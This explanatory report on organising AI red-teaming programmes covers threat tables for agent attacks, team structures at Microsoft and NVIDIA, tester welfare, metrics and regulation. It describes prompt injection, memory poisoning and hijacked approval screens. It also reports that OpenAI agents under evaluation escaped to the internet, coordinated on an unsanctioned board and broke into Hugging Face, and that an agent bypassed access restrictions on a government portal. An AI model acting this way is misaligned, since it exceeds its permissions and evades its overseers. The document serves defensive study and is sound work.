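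| Goal hijacking | Instructions that look like part of the task quietly give the agent a different goal | Yes, the broker's email does this |
| Trust escalation between agents | One agent lies to another about its identity or permissions | No, it works alone |
| Visual attacks on computer-use agents | Something on a screen looks harmless to a person but instructs the agent | No, unless it learns to operate a browser |
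| Session context contamination | Material planted early in a session biases later steps | Yes, in long email threads |
| MCP and plug-in abuse | A malicious tool server exploits the protocol, for example to override a trusted server | Only if it connects to such servers |
| Capability or architecture disclosure | The agent reveals its tools, its instructions or the rules for when it asks for approval | Yes |

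The tests also changed Microsoft's view of which failures matter most. Indirect prompt injection was still the most reliable way to attack the products, and testers often combined it with memory poisoning so that one successful injection affected later sessions. Contaminated sessions were hard to detect because no single step looked wrong, and most of the products had no way to analyse a session as a whole. Testers got past human approval steps more consistently than any other safeguard. Microsoft describes these frequencies only in words such as "high", so another company can't tell how its own product compares.

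The finding about approval matters to the example assistant's makers because they had assumed that only 5 per cent of stolen prices would get past the exit. They decide to measure that figure again with estimators who don't know a test is under way. They also adopt one of Microsoft's new recommendations and build the text on the approval screen from the action the tool will take. A hijacked assistant that wrote the text itself could describe the email to the broker as a routine reply.

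Disclosure may also require new triage rules. Microsoft's November 2024 severity classification put extraction of a product's hidden instructions out of scope. By June 2026 the company's red team had found that many of the team's most damaging attacks depended on learning such details, often just by asking the agent. In November 2026 the security company VulnCheck registered a flaw in a monitoring product whose chat assistant revealed its hidden instructions, and rated the flaw medium severity. The example assistant's makers used to close such reports as harmless, but now send them to the security team if the assistant has revealed when it skips approval.

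## Dividing the work between teams

Testing by harm category is easy to divide among testers, because each can take part of the list. For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China who test generative AI or work closely with those who do. One helps check a program that writes comments under posts on a large social media platform. The four members of his team are each responsible for a different set of banned keywords, and they discuss only those keywords.

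Nobody could divide a scenario like the stolen bid this way. Its testers have to understand mail servers, criminals and how construction companies bid for contracts. Whoever wrote the quick-reply button may have to make the fix, and the alerts may go to staff who have never met the testers. A company that moves from categories to scenarios therefore has to decide who writes the threat model, who attacks the product, who repairs it and who can stop its release.

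### Microsoft's AI Red Team

Microsoft set up its AI Red Team in 2018. At first the team looked mainly for ordinary security flaws and for ways to fool older machine learning models. It later took on harmful content too, and Microsoft's *3 takeaways from red teaming 100 generative AI products* (2025) calls it one of the first red teams in the industry to cover both security and harmful content. Bullwinkel and colleagues count more than 80 operations on over 100 products by October 2024. The yearly number of operations has grown from 67 in 2024, according to the technology news site DIGIT, to more than 100 in 2025, according to Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026*.

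Microsoft's red team only finds risks, and product teams have the resources to fix them. The red team also works with the Office of Responsible AI, which guides company policy, to define categories of harmful content. Microsoft has therefore kept its harm categories, but the red team uses them to describe the possible results of an attack scenario.

A tester who also has to repair flaws might be tempted to call one minor if fixing it would take three months. Giving the repairs to another team avoids this problem, but they then compete with new features for that team's time, so someone has to check that they get done.

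### A central team or testers in each product team

According to Microsoft's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), the company's AI Red Team tests the models and products that Microsoft designates as high risk, and it is independent of the teams that build them. Product teams generally test the rest themselves, with tools and guidance from experts, and Microsoft reviews their work when it assesses whether a product is ready to launch.

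Microsoft needs some arrangement like this because its central red team can't test everything. The company reviewed nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features before release in the year to June 2026. The red team runs a little over 100 operations a year, or about one for every 25 reviews. This comparison is rough, because the two figures cover different twelve-month periods and one operation can cover several products, but the team would still have to be many times larger to test every product and feature.

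A central team works on many products, so it can recognise a flaw it has seen before. It can also employ specialists who wouldn't have enough work on a single product team. Testers inside a product team know the product better and can test every release, but they may report to the manager whose launch their findings would delay.

The mixed arrangement depends on who decides which products are high risk. A product team that rates its own product can avoid the central team by choosing a low rating, perhaps innocently. Someone outside the team should confirm the rating, using factual questions such as whether the product reads text from strangers or can send money. Microsoft requires teams to notify its Office of Responsible AI of "sensitive uses", including those that could affect someone's physical safety or human rights. The company handled more than 450 sensitive-use reviews in the year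 to June 2026, over 30 per cent of them for agents.

### One team for security and content, or two

NVIDIA's *Defining LLM Red Teaming* distinguishes between security red teaming and content red teaming, which looks for output that breaks the rules set for a model. Judging how serious a security finding is usually takes someone with a traditional security background, while content findings usually need an ethics team, lawyers or other experts. NVIDIA has an LLM red team and an AI red team, and both check its models and infrastructure before release.

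The AI red team itself combines two professions, offensive security (people who attack systems with permission) and data science. In its introduction to the team, NVIDIA suggests who could do each part of an assessment if a company kept the skills apart:

| Work | Team likely to have the skills |
|---|---|
| Studying the target and finding ordinary software flaws | Offensive security |
| Finding weaknesses in the model, such as ways to extract its training data | Machine learning researchers |
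| Testing for harm and abuse, including bias | Responsible AI staff |

NVIDIA prefers to put security testers and data scientists on the same team or on neighbouring ones, because they learn from each other. Its security testers have become co-authors of academic papers, and its data scientists have been credited in the CVE register with finding software flaws. NVIDIA is describing its own experience and doesn't compare this arrangement with separate teams.

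Combining content testing and security testing skills is useful because some attacks need both. In one of NVIDIA's examples, an application runs a model's output as Python code. A content tester might notice that clever prompts can make the model write almost anything, and report a weak safeguard. A security tester might notice the code that runs the output, but assume the model only writes harmless sums. Together, they would see that an outsider can run commands on the server.

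Testing security and judging a model's replies take different skills. Someone who is excellent at breaking into servers may be a poor judge of a reply to a grieving widow, and few people want to do both jobs. A sensible compromise is to have two groups of specialists who share one threat model and one list of findings. They can then note which specialists each scenario needs.

Other large AI companies divide the work differently. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2025) mentions in-house security teams at Google and Meta, and a network of outside experts whom OpenAI brings in for particular projects. Companies also investigate misuse by real customers. Google's Threat Intelligence Group does some of this work for Gemini, and Anthropic studies the accounts it bans. Whoever writes a company's scenarios should talk to these investigators regularly, since they know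 what attackers have tried.

### Outside testers and subject experts

Microsoft's *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming*, published in July 2026, argues that no single internal team can fully replicate the specialist, linguistic and regional knowledge needed to find many high-risk failures. The company has started an External Red Team Alliance with 18 universities on six continents.

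AI tools can't yet fully replace subject experts in red teaming. Bullwinkel and colleagues found in 2025 that a language model can judge whether a reply contains hate speech or explicit sexual content, but is less reliable at assessing replies about medicine, cybersecurity or weapons. In several operations, the red team asked subject experts to assess replies that neither the team nor a model could evaluate.

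The red team tested Microsoft's Phi-3.5 models in Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and English. Microsoft had used only English in the later stage of training, which teaches a model to refuse bad requests, but the refusals carried over surprisingly well to the other three languages. All four languages have plenty of text for a model to learn from, so the result may not apply to languages with less, such as Hausa or Quechua. Translating an English test also isn't enough if people in another country would consider different replies harmful. For example, some countries may treat a joke about a king as a crime.

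An expert in the subject may still misjudge the users. One of Ren and colleagues' interviewees worked on an AI therapy product that psychologists had helped design. The psychologists supplied standard questionnaires, which work well when a clinician gives them to a patient. Users found them confusing or irritating when they came from an AI, so the company shortened them. A team testing such a product should ask a psychologist which replies are dangerous, and also watch ordinary people use it.

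Outside testers may be less independent than they seem, because the client pays them. Two of the people Ren and colleagues interviewed worked for firms that test other companies' AI, and both described pressure to let the defenders win. One had helped test weather prediction software. His team got into the system through a back door and paused the sensors that supplied it with data. The project's leaders were furious and ordered the team to stop the attacks. A contract can offer some protection, for example by letting the testers report directly to someone senior who isn't responsible for the launch.

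### Attacking the defenders or working with them

In a traditional exercise, the red team attacks, the defenders (the blue team) try to stop it, and the two compare findings afterwards. In purple teaming, they work together throughout. The attackers try something, the defenders change the product, and the attackers immediately try to get around the change. Bullwinkel and colleagues think this may make attacks more expensive than a single round of red teaming, partly because a fix can create new risks. Microsoft used repeated cycles of attack and repair to make its Phi-3 models safer.

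In small teams, the same people often attack a product and work out how to repair it. Several of Ren and colleagues' interviewees did both because their employers had few staff and wanted quick results. One interviewee described a drawback of this arrangement, saying that testers who know how the developers trained a model tend to look for flaws along the same lines, so they try attacks that the developers have already defended against.

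This suggests using the two methods at different times. During development, joint work is quicker because a developer can explain in a minute what an outsider might need two days to discover. Before an important release, people who didn't help build the defences should attack the product knowing only what the scenario's attacker would know. A joint exercise also can't show whether the staff who watch the alerts would notice an attack when they aren't expecting one.

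### From design review to release

In February 2026 Microsoft (2026) announced an expansion of its Secure Development Lifecycle (SDL), the set of practices it uses to build security into software. The new guidance covers six areas:

- threat modelling for AI
- observability, which means being able to see what an AI system is doing
- protection of an AI system's memory
- the identities and permissions of agents
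- the release and management of models
- mechanisms for shutting a system down safely

Microsoft also wants security staff to change how they work by writing requirements and modelling threats with the engineers, testing the defences on real workloads, and giving guidance that feels like "partnership (not policing)". One reason is that models, tools and agents now change faster than a traditional review can follow. Another is that AI risks often start in business processes or interface design, which the SDL used to leave to other specialists. For example, whether people read an approval screen is as much a question for a designer as for a security engineer.

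The announcement is mostly a statement of intent, but Microsoft has since added threat modelling techniques for agents to both the SDL and its Responsible AI Standard, the company's internal rules for AI. More than 3,000 engineers have attended workshops on the techniques. Microsoft evidently expects ordinary product engineers to do much of the work.

A company could divide the whole process as follows. The division borrows from Microsoft and NVIDIA, but the last column is a recommendation and doesn't describe what either company does.

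| Stage | Who does the work | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Design review | A product engineer writes the threat model with a designer, a product manager and a security engineer | The product manager and the security engineer agree what the product must never do |
| Risk rating | The product team answers a fixed set of questions | Someone outside the team confirms the rating |
| Testing | The central red team for high-risk products, the product team for others | The testers choose the attacks, within the rules of engagement |
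| Repair | The product team | The product team chooses the fix, and the testers decide whether it works |
| Release review | The product team presents the results and the remaining risks | The head of security or of responsible AI may block the release |
| Residual risk | The product team describes what could still happen and what it might cost | A senior executive accepts the risk in writing or refuses it |
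| After release | Support and monitoring staff | The engineer on call may switch off a feature |

The product engineer should write the threat model because it has to change whenever the product does. If a security specialist writes it alone, the engineers may never read it, and it will be out of date by the time the specialist returns.

Both companies have a way to stop a release. The web page for Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* describes a central pre-release check that teams have dealt with the risks. For its most capable models, Microsoft promises to pause development and deployment if it finds a risk it can't sufficiently reduce. If a model falls short, NVIDIA postpones its release until the developers have improved it.

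The power to block a release and the power to accept a risk should belong to different people. A product manager who wants to launch soon is a poor judge of whether a flaw can wait. A security chief gains nothing from the launch, so they might block it over a fairly small risk. If the two disagree, someone responsible for both the income and the damage should decide. That person should be senior enough for the size of the risk, since a manager with a budget of $50,000 can't sensibly accept one that might cost the company $1 million.

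NVIDIA describes a similar principle for systems that don't comply with a company's security standards. Ideally, management has filed and approved an exception for each one. It helps to give each exception an end date, such as 90 days after launch. Otherwise a temporary exception can easily last for years because nobody has a reason to review it.

A team can release a feature as a preview before releasing it fully. Microsoft describes how it developed Browse with Copilot, a feature that performs tasks on the web. The team mapped prompt injection and privacy risks, staged realistic attacks and added several layers of defence. It then launched the feature as a preview, with user controls and ways to send feedback. A preview limits the damage from a missed flaw if it has few users or narrow permissions.

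### Late tests and short deadlines

Practitioners describe a less orderly process. Eleven of the people Ren and colleagues interviewed said testing began only after the software had been built, and four said it sometimes began just before release. The researchers recruited interviewees through social networks and personal referrals, and more than half had less than a year's experience of red teaming.

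Some findings are almost unwelcome when testing happens late. If testers discover during the design review that an assistant shouldn't combine strangers' emails with confidential files, an engineer can fix the problem by redrawing a diagram. A week before launch, the same finding may force the company to rebuild much of the product. On the fifth day of one exercise, a tester's boss hinted that the defenders ought to win because this would save a lot of trouble later. The same tester described a government project in which six junior testers faced 17 senior engineers.

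External rules can also encourage a company to do the minimum. One interviewee tested a government chatbot against a list of four or five thousand sensitive terms. An engineer at an online shopping company said the company didn't want to be the worst in the industry at AI safety, but aimed to be "the second least" compliant. Replacing the list with scenarios won't help much if managers still want just enough testing to avoid a regulator's attention.

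Eleven interviewees had high hopes for automated testing tools but didn't rely on the ones available, which they described as inaccurate or unsuited to their work. Microsoft's experience was better, and Bullwinkel and colleagues say its tool PyRIT let the team move away from fully manual testing. Microsoft built PyRIT for its own needs and has staff who can adapt it, which may explain much of the difference.

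Testers also need to communicate with people from other professions. *PersonaTeaming* (2026) notes that red teaming now often involves policy analysts, subject experts and product managers, who may not know the technical vocabulary. The paper suggests that describing an attacker as a person may help these colleagues contribute. Scenarios have the same advantage, because a product manager who has never heard of indirect prompt injection can still say whether a rival would pay someone to steal a bid.

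Skills spread mostly from person to person. According to NVIDIA's summary of their study, Inie, Stray and Derczynski interviewed dozens of people who attack language models, including security professionals, researchers, hobbyists and artists. They found that red teaming was largely manual and that people took ideas from each other's techniques and prompts. A company that places its testers in 30 different product teams should therefore give them a regular meeting and a shared library of attacks.

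All this evidence has limits. Ren and colleagues studied only 17 people in one country, five of them university researchers. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, which draws on 22 interviews of 40 to 60 minutes, points out that companies often keep this work confidential, so researchers can rarely watch it. They mostly rely on what practitioners remember and are willing to say. Still, the complaint about late testing is plausible, since it came from people at several organisations and wasn't flattering to their employers.

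### Protecting testers from harm

Scenario testing can be harder on testers than sorting replies into categories. A content moderator looks at disturbing material that someone else made, while a red teamer may spend days pretending to be a child abuser or a violent extremist and has to think of ways to get worse material out of the model. Pendse and colleagues call this "interactional labor" and cite reports of guilt, nightmares and intrusive thoughts among people who do it.

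Knowing that the other party is a machine may help less than one would expect. Pendse and colleagues mention an experiment in which volunteers gave electric shocks to a virtual character. The volunteers knew she wasn't real but still showed physical signs of stress, even when they could communicate with her only by text.

Since little research exists on protecting red teamers, Pendse and colleagues borrow ideas from other professions:

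| Profession | Existing practice | Version for red teamers |
|---|---|---|
| Actors | They mark the end of a role and discuss with others how it felt | Use a separate account for attacks, and hold a debriefing afterwards |
| Social workers | Managers give them a varied caseload | Alternate disturbing topics with other projects |
| Conflict photographers | They learn their own signs of stress and limit their exposure | Write down the signs beforehand, and stop when they appear |

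The paper includes no tests of these measures on red teamers, so they are reasonable guesses. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) lists simpler measures, such as warning testers about sensitive content, encouraging breaks, monitoring their mood and letting them choose topics or opt out.

Some companies have recognised the problem. According to Pendse and colleagues, OpenAI mentions mental health resources, fair pay and informed consent in its account of its work with outside testers, and Anthropic measured its testers' wellbeing and found they felt positive about the work. Microsoft's red team says testers need to be able to step away from a task. But Ren and colleagues found that most of their interviewees' employers offered no formal psychological support.

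The right to opt out can also be unfair in practice. One woman told Ren and colleagues that men on her team had complained about testing for AI-generated pornography or had left. She said managers had gradually given the work to women, whom they considered less likely to quit. Managers should check who takes over a task when someone refuses it. Contractors need extra care because they may have no health benefits and may have signed agreements not to discuss their work. Those agreements should at least let them talk to a therapist or other testers about how the work affects them.

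### A company with one security engineer

Most companies that build on language models will never have a red team. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues surveyed seven developers at the small company whose email-reading product they had analysed. The developers read a report on the three threat modelling methods and rated each one on a six-point scale, but didn't try the methods. They gave the highest ratings to the only method that came with a software tool. To adopt any of the methods, they wanted templates, a short training session, integration with their existing ticketing system and clear ownership of the work. One said that the team wouldn't have noticed on its own that data could leak through cloud services.

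These are the views of seven people about methods they hadn't used. But their requests would cost very little, and a company of 20 people with one security engineer could build its process around them:

1. Before work starts on a feature, the developer responsible for it spends an hour filling in a one-page template with the engineer. It covers whose text the product reads, what it can do and what it must never do.
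2. The two of them write three scenarios with someone from customer support, who knows what users really ask for. At least one scenario involves an ordinary user.
3. The engineer and a developer from a different project spend two days attacking a test copy. A free tool runs known attacks overnight.
4. Each finding becomes an ordinary ticket with a named owner and a date.
5. The engineer may delay the release if the product does something on the "never do" list. Only the chief executive can overrule this, in writing and for a limited time.

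The fifth step is hardest in a small company, where the chief executive may have promised the feature to a customer. It is much easier to agree on the rule months before a launch than the evening before.

An engineer working alone shouldn't try to cover everything. If the product might talk to people in distress, the company could pay a psychologist for a day to review sample conversations. It should hire specialists for tests that involve very disturbing material, because the engineer has no colleagues to share that work with. Hiring an outside security tester is also worth the money before the product gains a dangerous new ability, such as making payments.

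NVIDIA recommends that companies practise for incidents with tabletop exercises, in which people talk through an imagined problem without attacking anything. In one example, somebody has left a storage folder open to the public, and a stranger has changed the files of a model that customers are using. The staff have to work out who is responsible for the model and whether that person would know it had changed.

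## Judging whether the programme works

A customer about to give an AI agent access to payroll can't repeat the supplier's tests, and neither can the manager who approves the launch or the auditor a year later. They have to judge the programme from documents, a few figures and some spot checks. A company can produce impressive documents without testing much, so it helps to know what each one proves.

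### What to ask for

| Document | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| A map of the product, with a date and version | The team knew which data, tools and outsiders to consider | Whether the map matches the running product |
| A list of actors, with the evidence for each | Why the team expects these attackers and users | Whether someone else will attack |
| A table linking each scenario to its test, fix and owner | Whether findings led to repairs, and who is responsible for the rest | Whether the tests were hard enough |
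| A list of what the team didn't test | Where the results stop | How dangerous the untested parts are |
| Residual risks that a named person has accepted | Someone with authority knew about the risk before launch | Whether the estimate of the risk is right |

An actor listed only as "hackers", with no supporting logs or published case, suggests that the team started from a technique and added the attacker later.

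The table of scenarios is usually the most revealing document. For the finance assistant that reads invoices, part of it might look like this (the figures are invented):

| Scenario | Test | Result | Fix | Owner | Retest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A swindler hides instructions in an invoice to change a supplier's bank details | 40 emails in 8 wordings | 6 emails changed the details | A person phones the supplier before any change | Head of payments | 40 new emails, no changes |
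| An accountant repeats a request and the assistant pays twice | 200 repeated requests | 3 double payments | A check for duplicates | Nobody yet | Not done |
| A supplier's former employee edits an old contract in a shared folder | Not tested | – | – | – | – |

The second row should worry an assessor most, because the company knows about the flaw and nobody is fixing it. The third row is a gap, but the company has admitted it. Even the first row is worth questioning, because an attack that works 5 per cent of the time has about a one in eight chance of failing 40 times in a row.

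Each row should have a fuller record behind it. OWASP's *GenAI Red Teaming Guide* (2025) covers testing of the model, its safeguards, the infrastructure and the product in use. OWASP wants every finding to include the test case, the evidence, an impact assessment and specific recommendations.

An assessor should also ask what the testers were told to look for. In the 2026 experiment on red-teaming instructions, Feffer and colleagues found that changing the type of harm named in the instructions typically shifted the odds of a successful attack by a factor of about 1.24, compared with about 1.31 for changing the model under attack. A finding of little psychological harm may therefore reflect the instructions as much as the product.

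### Checking the documents against the product

A document describes what should happen. Goli (2026), in *Five Questions Security Teams Must Be Able to Answer*, points out that a policy of least privilege doesn't prove that an agent had only the permissions it needed at the time of an incident. Praneetha Goli, an AI engineer at the bank Capital One, suggests asking for evidence on each agent:

- who owns it, who approved it and which identity it uses
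- the permissions in force when it took a particular action
- why the action was allowed, as recorded by separate software and not by the model itself
- what the agent had read beforehand, and where that came from
- a log that connects the original task to the final action, and a tested way to stop the agent

In July 2026, OpenAI agents under evaluation exploited flaws in an internal package-management service, reached the internet and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Goli, an investigation by the research groups METR and Redwood Research found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them later took part in the attack. A list of each agent's permissions would not have explained how the agents influenced one another.

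Not every agent needs this much record-keeping. One that summarises public documents can do with less than one that moves money.

The assessor should choose the spot checks, because a company will show its best work. They might pick an action from last week's logs and ask the team to trace it back to a request, or pick a flaw that the team has marked as fixed and watch someone try the attack again. They might also ask an engineer what changed last month and check whether the change appears on the map.

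Companies that hire an outside testing firm face a similar problem. Help Net Security's *Picking an AI red teaming vendor is getting harder* reports that many buyers struggle to tell whether a firm can test a real system or only run a packaged set of jailbreak prompts. OWASP's published criteria for choosing a firm include realistic threat models. Before signing, a buyer can check for this by asking the firm who would attack the product and how the testers would know that the attack had succeeded. A firm that asks only which model the product uses probably plans to test only the model.

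### Figures that mislead

The number of prompts tried is the easiest figure to inflate. A tool can send 50,000 versions of one attack overnight without testing the part of the product that makes payments.

Two attack success rates may not measure the same thing. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examined a study that credited a new jailbreak method with an 89 per cent success rate, against 31 per cent for an older one. The new method had far more chances to succeed because it sampled 392 replies to each harmful request and kept the most promising, while the older method had only one reply.

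The judge that decides whether an attack succeeded can also distort the rate. If *a* is the true success rate, the expected measured rate is:

measured rate = (share of real successes the judge catches) × *a* + (share of failures it wrongly counts as successes) × (1 − *a*)

Suppose attacks succeed half the time against each of two products, and the judge is right about 80 per cent of the replies from each. On the first product, it catches 90 per cent of successful attacks and wrongly counts 30 per cent of failed ones as successes, so the measured success rate is 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5, or 60 per cent. On the second, it catches 76 per cent and wrongly counts 16 per cent, so the measured rate is 46 per cent. A customer would conclude that the second product is safer, although the two are equally safe.

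The judge that scores the replies is often another AI model. CSET found that more than half of the testing tools it reviewed used AI scorers, and that their documentation did not discuss how reliable the scores were. An assessor should ask how many of this product's replies a person checked, and how often that person disagreed with the judge.

The number of harm categories ticked can also mislead, because the prompts used to test a category may be poor. Chouldechova and colleagues looked at ten prompts that another study had used to test whether models broke OpenAI's rules on political activities. Answering one would clearly have broken the rules, seven were borderline and two were clearly allowed. A model that answered all ten would have looked dangerous, while one that refused them all, including the two that were clearly allowed, would have passed.

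A red-team report can also exaggerate a danger by leaving out a baseline. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* argues that reports rarely measure what a motivated person could do with ordinary tools such as a web search.

### Better measures

After each real incident, the team checks whether the threat model already contained a scenario for it, and tracks the share of incidents that were covered. If nine of last year's 12 incidents were covered, the share is 75 per cent, and the team can use the other three to decide where to look next. A scenario should count only if it specifies the actor, the route and the result, because a vague entry such as "prompt injection" would cover almost any incident. Most companies have few serious incidents, so they should also include near misses and attacks on similar products.

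Teams should measure time to fix from when a tester finds a flaw to when a retest fails to reproduce it. The average for fixed flaws can hide the worst cases. If a team fixes four flaws in less than a week and leaves a fifth open for 200 days, that average is still under a week. A better report gives the median and the age of the oldest serious flaw still open.

The **recurrence rate** is the share of repaired flaws that reappear in a later release. A rate of zero is informative only if the team has rerun the old attacks against that release.

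OWASP suggests several other measures, including the rate at which testers discover flaws, the time to detect an attack and the share of false positives. The discovery rate is hard to interpret because it can rise when the testers improve or when the product gets worse. OWASP considers the real measure to be whether the exercise effectively tested the agreed uses and attack scenarios.

It is hard to find an organisation that has published any of the three main measures for a whole AI testing programme, but easier to find figures for individual cases. Microsoft, for example, took about four months to finish fixing EchoLeak. Goli describes a case in which an OpenAI agent got around access restrictions on an Australian government portal and opened non-public files on 18 June 2026. Services Australia, the agency responsible, heard about it on 10 September, making the time to notification 84 days.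 One case is not enough to show how quickly a company usually acts.

The closest public equivalents to the share of incidents foreseen cover the whole industry. In August 2026, OWASP released a new edition of its list of the ten main risks for language model applications. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that practitioners ranked prompt injection first for the third time, although relatively few recorded incidents involved it. Michael Bargury of Zenity, a security company that sponsors the project, says in OWASP's announcement (2026) that expert opinion and the incident record agree most clearly on excessive agency, which ranks third.

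Catalogues can also be incomplete. *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI-Based Systems* (2025) reports that eight cases in a public database of AI incidents were missing from MITRE's ATLAS. ATLAS has grown since then, but a company that covers every technique in a catalogue could still miss attacks that have already happened elsewhere.

### The charge of theatre

Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) argued in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* that presenting red teaming as a cure for every AI risk came close to security theatre, meaning precautions that make people feel safer without making them much safer. They studied six early exercises, on models from Microsoft, OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic and at the hacker conference DEF CON. Every exercise found problematic behaviour, but none led to a decision to withhold the model. The published accounts often made it hard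 to tell whether developers had dealt with the risks, and only half gave specific examples of what the testers had found.

The exercises also had vague aims. Some testers with little time kept returning to one type of harm because it was easy to produce, and neglected more difficult ones. But Feffer and colleagues did not want companies to stop red teaming, because in all six cases it had revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed.

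The paper's evidence is now dated. It came from public accounts of a handful of early models, and companies may have done more in private. Microsoft and NVIDIA have since described ways of stopping or delaying a release. The paper's list of questions is still useful to an assessor, who could ask what level of risk the company had decided, before the exercise, to accept, whether the testers' resources matched a real attacker's, and who was responsible for the repairs.

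*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) argues that red teaming began as a way for military planners to challenge their own assumptions, but that AI companies mostly use it to find flaws in models they have already built. The paper says that red teaming becomes "merely a performative exercise" if a company has no process for tracking findings, fixing them and checking that the fixes cause no new problems.

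The paper would extend red teaming to seven stages of a system's life:

| Stage | A question for the red team |
|---|---|
| Inception | Does this problem need AI at all? |
| Design | How might people rely on the system too much? |
| Data | Could someone plant harmful examples in the training data? |
| Development | What happens if an outside software library is compromised? |
| Deployment | Can the company undo a bad update safely? |
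| Maintenance | Would anyone notice a slow decline in quality? |
| Retirement | What private data remains in the backups? |

The first question can save the most money, because a company that decides not to build an agent doesn't have to defend one. But Majumdar and colleagues would add backups and project approval to "red teaming", a term that Feffer and colleagues had already criticised for covering too many activities. A company could still ask all seven questions and assign most of them to its existing privacy, legal and engineering reviews.

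Majumdar and colleagues acknowledge that their plan would require changes across an organisation and tools that don't yet exist, and that methods from cybersecurity may not transfer fully to AI. They argue for what companies should do but report no trial of the plan, so they provide no evidence that it reduces harm.

Practitioners have answered the charge that AI red teaming is theatre in two main ways. In one, Sinha and colleagues accept that it lacks structure and propose borrowing it from cyber red teams. Three of them also worked on the 2024 criticism, so the proposal and the criticism are closer than the word "theatre" suggests.

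The other reply is that critics sometimes expect the wrong thing from an exercise. Chouldechova and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft, note that red teams often try to prove that a failure can happen rather than measure how often it does. One successful theft of a payroll file is enough to justify a repair, even if nobody can calculate a success rate. This is a good defence of a team that reports the theft and fixes the flaw, but it doesn't support a company that advertises an exercise that found no failures as proof of safety.

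### Whether scenarios work better than categories

No study appears to have compared scenario-based and category-based programmes on outcomes such as incidents, losses or the time taken to fix flaws. The experiment on instructions comes closest, but it counted harmful replies and didn't track any product in use.

To compare the two methods properly, researchers could take 60 similar products, randomly assign half to each method, give every team the same budget and count serious incidents over two years. This would be difficult because serious incidents are so rare that 60 products might be too few, and because companies would have to share records they normally keep secret. Until someone runs such a study, a supplier who claims that scenario testing prevents a certain percentage of incidents should have to explain where the figure comes from.

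### What outside rules ask for

OWASP's red teaming guide recommends both methods. It lists risk categories such as toxicity and misinformation, and also advises teams to model threats and write scenarios whose outcomes matter to the people responsible for the risk.

OWASP also publishes voluntary lists of AI risks. OWASP (2025) says it designed its list of ten risks for agents in response to real incidents. The first entry is "Agent Goal Hijack", in which attackers use hidden prompts to steal data through an assistant. The list's categories are ways of attacking an agent, not types of offensive content. According to OWASP (2026), the 2026 list for language model applications adds attack scenarios and defences to its categories.

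Japan AISI, the Japanese government's AI safety institute, combines the methods. Teams following its guide first choose which aspects of safety to evaluate and which information to protect, then develop risk scenarios, and only then write attack scenarios.

NIST's guidance is voluntary for private companies. Its Generative AI Profile of July 2024 starts from a list of 12 risk categories. According to OWASP, NIST also urges teams in the profile to consider the stage of the product's life, the source of each risk and whether the risk lies in the model, the infrastructure or the wider ecosystem. In December 2025 NIST published a preliminary draft of a cybersecurity profile for AI, which describes the results a security programme should achieve but doesn't prescribe testing by scenario or by harm category.

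Since August 2025, the EU AI Act has legally required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, including through documented adversarial testing, and to reduce the serious risks they find. The Act's timetable allows the European Commission to fine these developers from August 2026. The Act doesn't require them to use either attack scenarios or a list of content categories.

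The accompanying code of practice for general-purpose models, from July 2025, is a voluntary way to show compliance. Developers who follow its safety chapter have to use both methods, considering four named risks (weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation) and writing scenarios for how serious risks could arise.

These duties fall mainly on the company that develops the model. A company that rents a model and builds a product on it has other duties, which depend on what the product does. For example, software that screens job applicants generally counts as high-risk, and its provider has to consider foreseeable misuse as well as intended use. The Act originally set August 2026 as the start date for most high-risk duties, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay. A company should therefore check which date applies to its product.

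| Source | Scenarios or categories | Legal status |
|---|---|---|
| OWASP's red teaming guide | Both | Voluntary |
| OWASP's list for agents | Categories of attack | Voluntary |
| Japan AISI's guide | Both | Voluntary |
| NIST's Generative AI Profile | Mainly categories | Voluntary |
| NIST's draft cybersecurity profile for AI | Neither; it describes results | Voluntary |
| EU AI Act, on the most capable general-purpose models | Neither; it requires adversarial testing | Binding |
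| EU code of practice | Both | Voluntary, but helps to show compliance |

A contract can require security work that would otherwise be voluntary. OWASP's guide cites Microsoft's Customer Copyright Commitment, a promise to defend customers against certain copyright claims, which requires start-ups to carry out red teaming. A customer buying an agent can likewise use the contract to require the scenario table, the retests and a deadline for fixing serious flaws.
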